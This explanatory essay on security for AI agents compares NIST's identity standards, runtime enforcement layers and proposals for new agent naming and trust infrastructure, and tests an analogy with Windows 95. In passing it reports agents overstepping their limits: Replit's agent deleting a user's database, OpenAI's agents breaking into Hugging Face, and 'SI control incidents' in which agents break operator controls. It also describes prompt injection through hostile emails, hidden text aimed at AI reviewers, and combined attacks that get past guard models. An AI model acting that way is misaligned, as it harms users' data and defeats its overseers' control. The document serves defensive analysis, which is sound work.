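After Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, the company's main fix was to separate development and production databases, as careful software companies did long before agents existed. If most agent failures are like that one, companies mainly need to apply what they already know. Some specialists roughly agree and would build on existing standards. Others would keep those standards for logins and tokens but add a new layer that checks everything the model tries to do. A third group thinks agents need new foundations, including a new way for agents to find, name and trust each other.

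### Old bad habits

NIST's *Back to the Future*, the August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, makes the case for existing standards. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that companies are putting features ahead of security, and so reviving weaknesses that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate. For each bad habit, they point to something better:

| Bad habit | Suggested replacement |
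|---|---|
| Giving an agent the user's password | A separate identity for each agent, using SPIFFE and OAuth |
| Long-lived keys | Short-lived tokens for one service, tied to a private key by an OAuth extension called DPoP |
| Overly broad access | Rich Authorization Requests, Transaction Tokens, and AuthZEN, a standard way for services to ask a separate policy system for a decision |
| Running agents on the user's local account | A sandbox or a hardened harness |
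| Too many approval prompts | Plans that the user approves in advance |

Published standards cover much of the advice on passwords, keys and access, but Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that there may be no standard yet for approval prompts.

The best argument for this approach is that a company benefits as soon as it replaces a shared key, even if nobody else changes anything. SSH spread quickly for the same reason. The eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* partly support NIST's diagnosis, since at least six of them exploited excessive permissions. But in all eleven, sensitive data went somewhere it shouldn't have, and none of the standards in NIST's post tracks data after an agent has read it.

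The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA also started from established frameworks for cybersecurity and incident response when they wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train the most capable agents. The agencies still had to define a new kind of event, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's controls, although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. One of the ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume work.

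Several readers objected in comments on NIST's August post. One wrote that permissions control an agent's reach "but not what the agent does with the permission". A commenter from Hushmesh, which is developing an alternative architecture, argued that an agent is only as trustworthy as the administrators, keys and servers of the company that runs it. When agents from several companies work together, a service has to trust all of those companies.

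### A new layer around the model

People who want a new enforcement layer start from the objection about what agents do with their permissions. They would leave most identity systems in place and have ordinary code check each of the model's actions, because they assume the model may be wrong or hostile.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this layer would be necessary even with better models. Instructions in ordinary language are often ambiguous, so even a model that no attacker could fool would have to guess what the user had permitted. A guard model helps, but attackers can develop separate attacks against the agent and the guard, then combine them to get past both.

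Companies have begun to sell this layer. In September, Nvidia announced the Open Agent Safety Platform. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes it as a combination of runtime controls called OpenShell and optional hardware monitoring. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the idea, and some of its researchers helped write the position paper. The product is evidence that a company can add such a layer to agents now, but not that the layer will withstand a determined attacker. Customers still have to decide what the rules should allow.

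### New foundations

Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrade or Switch*, consider a more drastic change. They belong to Project NANDA, which works on registries where agents could look each other up. They expect trillions of agents that start, move and stop within seconds, and argue that the web's names, addresses and certificates may be too slow for them. In their view, agents will need to do three things that current systems handle badly:

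- find and assess an unfamiliar agent within milliseconds;
- withdraw a helper's authority immediately if it misbehaves;
- prove which code they are running and what they have done.

In a June 2025 paper, Raskar and colleagues compared upgrading the existing systems with switching to new ones. An upgrade would extend DNS and certificates. A switch would give each agent a permanent cryptographic identifier and add a new lookup service that finds the agent's current location. They estimated that the upgrade would take 12 to 18 months and the switch three to five years.

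Eighteen months later, most of their figures matter less than they seemed to.

| Concern | Figure in the paper | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow name changes | Up to 24–48 hours for a new DNS record to reach everyone | Still possible, but most agents can avoid it |
| Uneven adoption of IPv6, the newer address system | About 44% of traffic | Still uneven, but agents don't need their own addresses |
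| Overloaded routers | A million times more routes if a trillion agents had one each | Still true, but agents don't need their own routes |
| Slow cancellation of certificates | Minutes or longer | Manageable inside a company, unsolved between companies |
| Time needed to upgrade | 12–18 months | Too optimistic |

The DNS figure is a worst case, caused by Internet providers that keep old records too long. Raskar and colleagues note that changes can reach large providers in seconds. An agent that moves between machines also doesn't need a new record if it runs behind a gateway with a permanent name, because the gateway can track its location.

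Many agents can also share one address, as many websites do, so the calculations about addresses and routes are largely irrelevant. In one of them, the paper says that a billion agents would make a routing table of a million entries a million times larger, but the correct factor is a thousand.

Raskar and colleagues' better objection to shared addresses is that the company hosting the agents controls their names and can observe and slow all their traffic. This problem remains even with faster technology because the agents still depend on the host.

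Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production. Raskar and colleagues' upgrade relied partly on OCSP, a system for checking whether a certificate has been cancelled. Let's Encrypt closed its OCSP service in August 2025 and has moved towards shorter-lived certificates. Companies can use certificates that expire quickly instead of trying to cancel them, but even these don't let an agent stop a misbehaving helper within seconds.

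The upgrade estimate included a worldwide move to IPv6, which was unlikely from the start. Cloudflare's *Welcome to Agents Week* (2026) said in April that dropping IPv4, the older address system, "would break half the Internet". It's too early to test the estimate for the switch.

Raskar and colleagues compare the choice with the move from dial-up Internet to broadband. This comparison supports retrofitting at least as well as replacement, because DSL, an early form of broadband, ran over the same copper telephone lines with new equipment at each end. They conclude that some combination of upgrading and switching is most likely.

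Otsuka and colleagues make the stronger claim that identity for agents "must be designed from first principles". Agents can be copied, often keep no memory between tasks and have no legal standing, so methods designed for people fit them badly. But they also rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as production-ready and OAuth as partly adequate. Of the protocols they assess, only SAML, an older standard for logging in through a browser, fails outright. Their most serious complaint is that an agent with valid credentials can still do something its user never wanted. A new naming system would not prevent that either.

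Cloudflare, which sells computing services for agents, wants to build security into the way agents run instead of adding it afterwards. It compares today's agents to the first cars, which people called "horseless carriages". Many coding agents run in containers. Cloudflare's alternative is a lighter sandbox called an isolate, which starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, so a company could create a new one for every task. But Cloudflare is keeping containers for coding agents and supports MCP and other shared standards, so it too combines existing systems with new ones.

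The three positions conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different parts of the problem. NIST's advice covers identifying agents and deciding what they may access, the enforcement layer covers what agents do with that access, and Raskar and colleagues focus mainly on agents from organisations with no prior relationship. A company could follow NIST's advice this year, add an enforcement layer and leave the question of a global registry open.

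### Testing the comparison with Windows 95

In the Second Thoughts essay, Steve Newman compares agents with Windows 95. The comparison implies a history in which a system without internal boundaries becomes popular, attacks make its weaknesses intolerable, and its maker moves everyone to a secure design that already exists. Agents match some parts of this history better than others.

Windows 95 enforced almost no internal boundaries on programs. An agent's context is similar, because any text in it can influence any action, and so is a harness that gives the agent all of its user's rights. But the computer the agent runs on is much better protected than a 1995 PC, with a kernel that checks requests, separate accounts and usually some form of sandbox. Codex CLI could use an existing sandbox, while Microsoft had nothing comparable to turn on in Windows 95.

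Attacks on agents have been slower to force change. When Newman wrote his essay in 2025, the only real attacks he knew of were clumsy ones, such as hidden text in research papers that asked AI reviewers for praise. He expected this grace period to end sooner than it had for personal computers, which went 10 to 15 years before viruses became a serious problem.

Surveys suggest that it ended quickly, although their sponsors sell security for agents. The Paypers reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, commissioned by Token Security. Nearly two thirds reported an agent-related security incident in the past year. Of those, 61 percent reported exposed data and 43 percent reported disrupted operations. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by Zenity and released in April, found that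 nearly half of organisations had experienced such an incident. The same body published both surveys within months of each other, and the results differ too much for either to give a dependable rate. Together, they suggest that incidents are no longer rare.

Agents can cause security incidents without an outside attacker, as happened when Replit's agent deleted a database and when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Windows worms Slammer and Blaster each hit thousands of companies at once through a single flaw, so customers could see that Microsoft was responsible. When an agent deletes one company's files, it is easier to blame that company's settings, so agent makers probably face less pressure than Microsoft did after the worms.

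### Was there a secure design to move to?

Newman's main objection to his own comparison is that secure operating system designs were mature in 1995, but "we don't know how to do that for AI, even in principle".

Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a provable defence needs a security assumption, which is something the designer can safely assume an attacker cannot do. Cryptographers assume that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly, and operating system designers assume that attackers can't tamper with the trusted computing base. It is unclear what designers could assume for AI agents. They can't safely assume, for example, that the model will never obey a hostile email.

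Supporters of the enforcement layer reply that a designer can instead assume that an attacker who completely controls the model still can't change the policy, the sandbox or the code that checks requests. Windows NT worked in much the same way. It didn't make programs trustworthy, but unlike Windows 95, it could stop a malicious program from changing protected files. On this view, the model corresponds to an application, and nobody in 1995 knew how to make arbitrary applications safe either.

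Engineers also have long experience of building dependable systems from unpredictable parts. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a white paper funded by Microsoft, points out that the Internet's routing and congestion control have long relied on probabilistic behaviour. Agents are new in that the software deciding which action to take is itself unpredictable. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because messages lost to congestion aren't selected to help an attacker, as an agent's actions could be.

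Newman anticipated part of this reply in a footnote. He acknowledges good work on secure agents but says that every technique so far either seriously restricts what agents can do or makes attacks harder without ruling them out. CaMeL's results on AgentDyn support his claim, since it stopped every attack but completed no tasks.

Windows NT also imposed restrictions that broke many games, but developers could rewrite a game to use the new system's graphics functions, and players still got the same game. An agent that can't act on what it reads, however, has lost an ability that many people want it for. The reply to Newman therefore works when someone can set useful limits before the agent reads anything hostile, as with a payment to a known airline, but not for a request such as "do whatever this email asks".

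### Moving people and services

Microsoft took eight years to move home users to the NT core, partly because those users had to buy new software and often a new PC. Agent developers can make such a change much faster because they can update a hosted agent overnight, and users don't have to learn a new system when they still type requests in ordinary language.

The websites and services that agents use will take longer to change. Cloudflare expects many of them not to support MCP for a long time, so agents will have to keep using browsers to click through pages designed for people. Many early MCP servers are also thin wrappers around older interfaces. The old pages and interfaces will stay in use, as Telnet did, because someone still depends on them.

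A browser extension like ceLLMate can do for old websites roughly what NT's simulated PC did for old programs. But Microsoft controlled both Windows 95 and its replacement, so it could eventually stop selling Windows 95. No company has that much control over agents and the services they use. Google probably comes closest, with its own agents, browser and phone operating system.

### Less time to prepare

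About 8 percent of US households had a computer in 1984, and the share did not reach half until about 2000. Large companies are adopting agents much faster. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report a survey by their own firm, McKinsey, which advises companies on AI. Forty percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent.

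The US Census Bureau's survey is much larger and has no commercial sponsor, but it counts any use of AI, including simple chatbots. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from its figures that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI in October 2026, compared with 23.8 percent of firms with 20 to 49. According to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, the share of all firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The figure rose to about 18 percent when the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead, which makes the long-term trend harder to interpret.

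Fast adoption gives standards bodies less time. Companies are connecting agents to each other while the rules for delegation are still drafts. Any insecure shortcut companies rely on now will be harder to remove later, as happened on Windows XP with programs written to run with administrator rights.

Adoption is growing mainly in large organisations, which should help NIST's approach because many of them already have staff and software for managing identities. But those staff can only manage agents they know about. In the survey Token Security commissioned, 82 percent of organisations had found agents in their systems that they hadn't known were there.

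### Replacement software written by AI

Microsoft kept Windows 95 compatible with old programs partly because rewriting thousands of them would have been slow and expensive. Coding agents have made such work cheaper. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with these tools.

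A company could use a coding agent to build a narrow interface to an old database, through which agents can look up an order but not delete one. The coding agent could also draft the sitemaps that ceLLMate needs, which Meng and colleagues wrote by hand. But no outside vendor supplies patches for in-house software, so if thousands of companies each write their own interface, each has to find and fix its own mistakes.

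AI can also help with verification. In 2009, researchers proved that seL4, a kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, followed its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. Language models can now write proofs of this kind, and a separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model. This makes a fully verified reference monitor for agents much more realistic than it was for Anderson's panel.

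A proof of the monitor's correctness would show only that it follows its specification, so engineers would still need a reliable way to turn the user's request into the right limits.

New code can also create new risks. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* warns that AI companies may have their models rewrite critical systems for speed, which would give attackers much more to attack.

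Cheaper programming will probably help least with trust between companies, because the main obstacle there, as with DNSSEC, is weak incentives rather than a lack of software.
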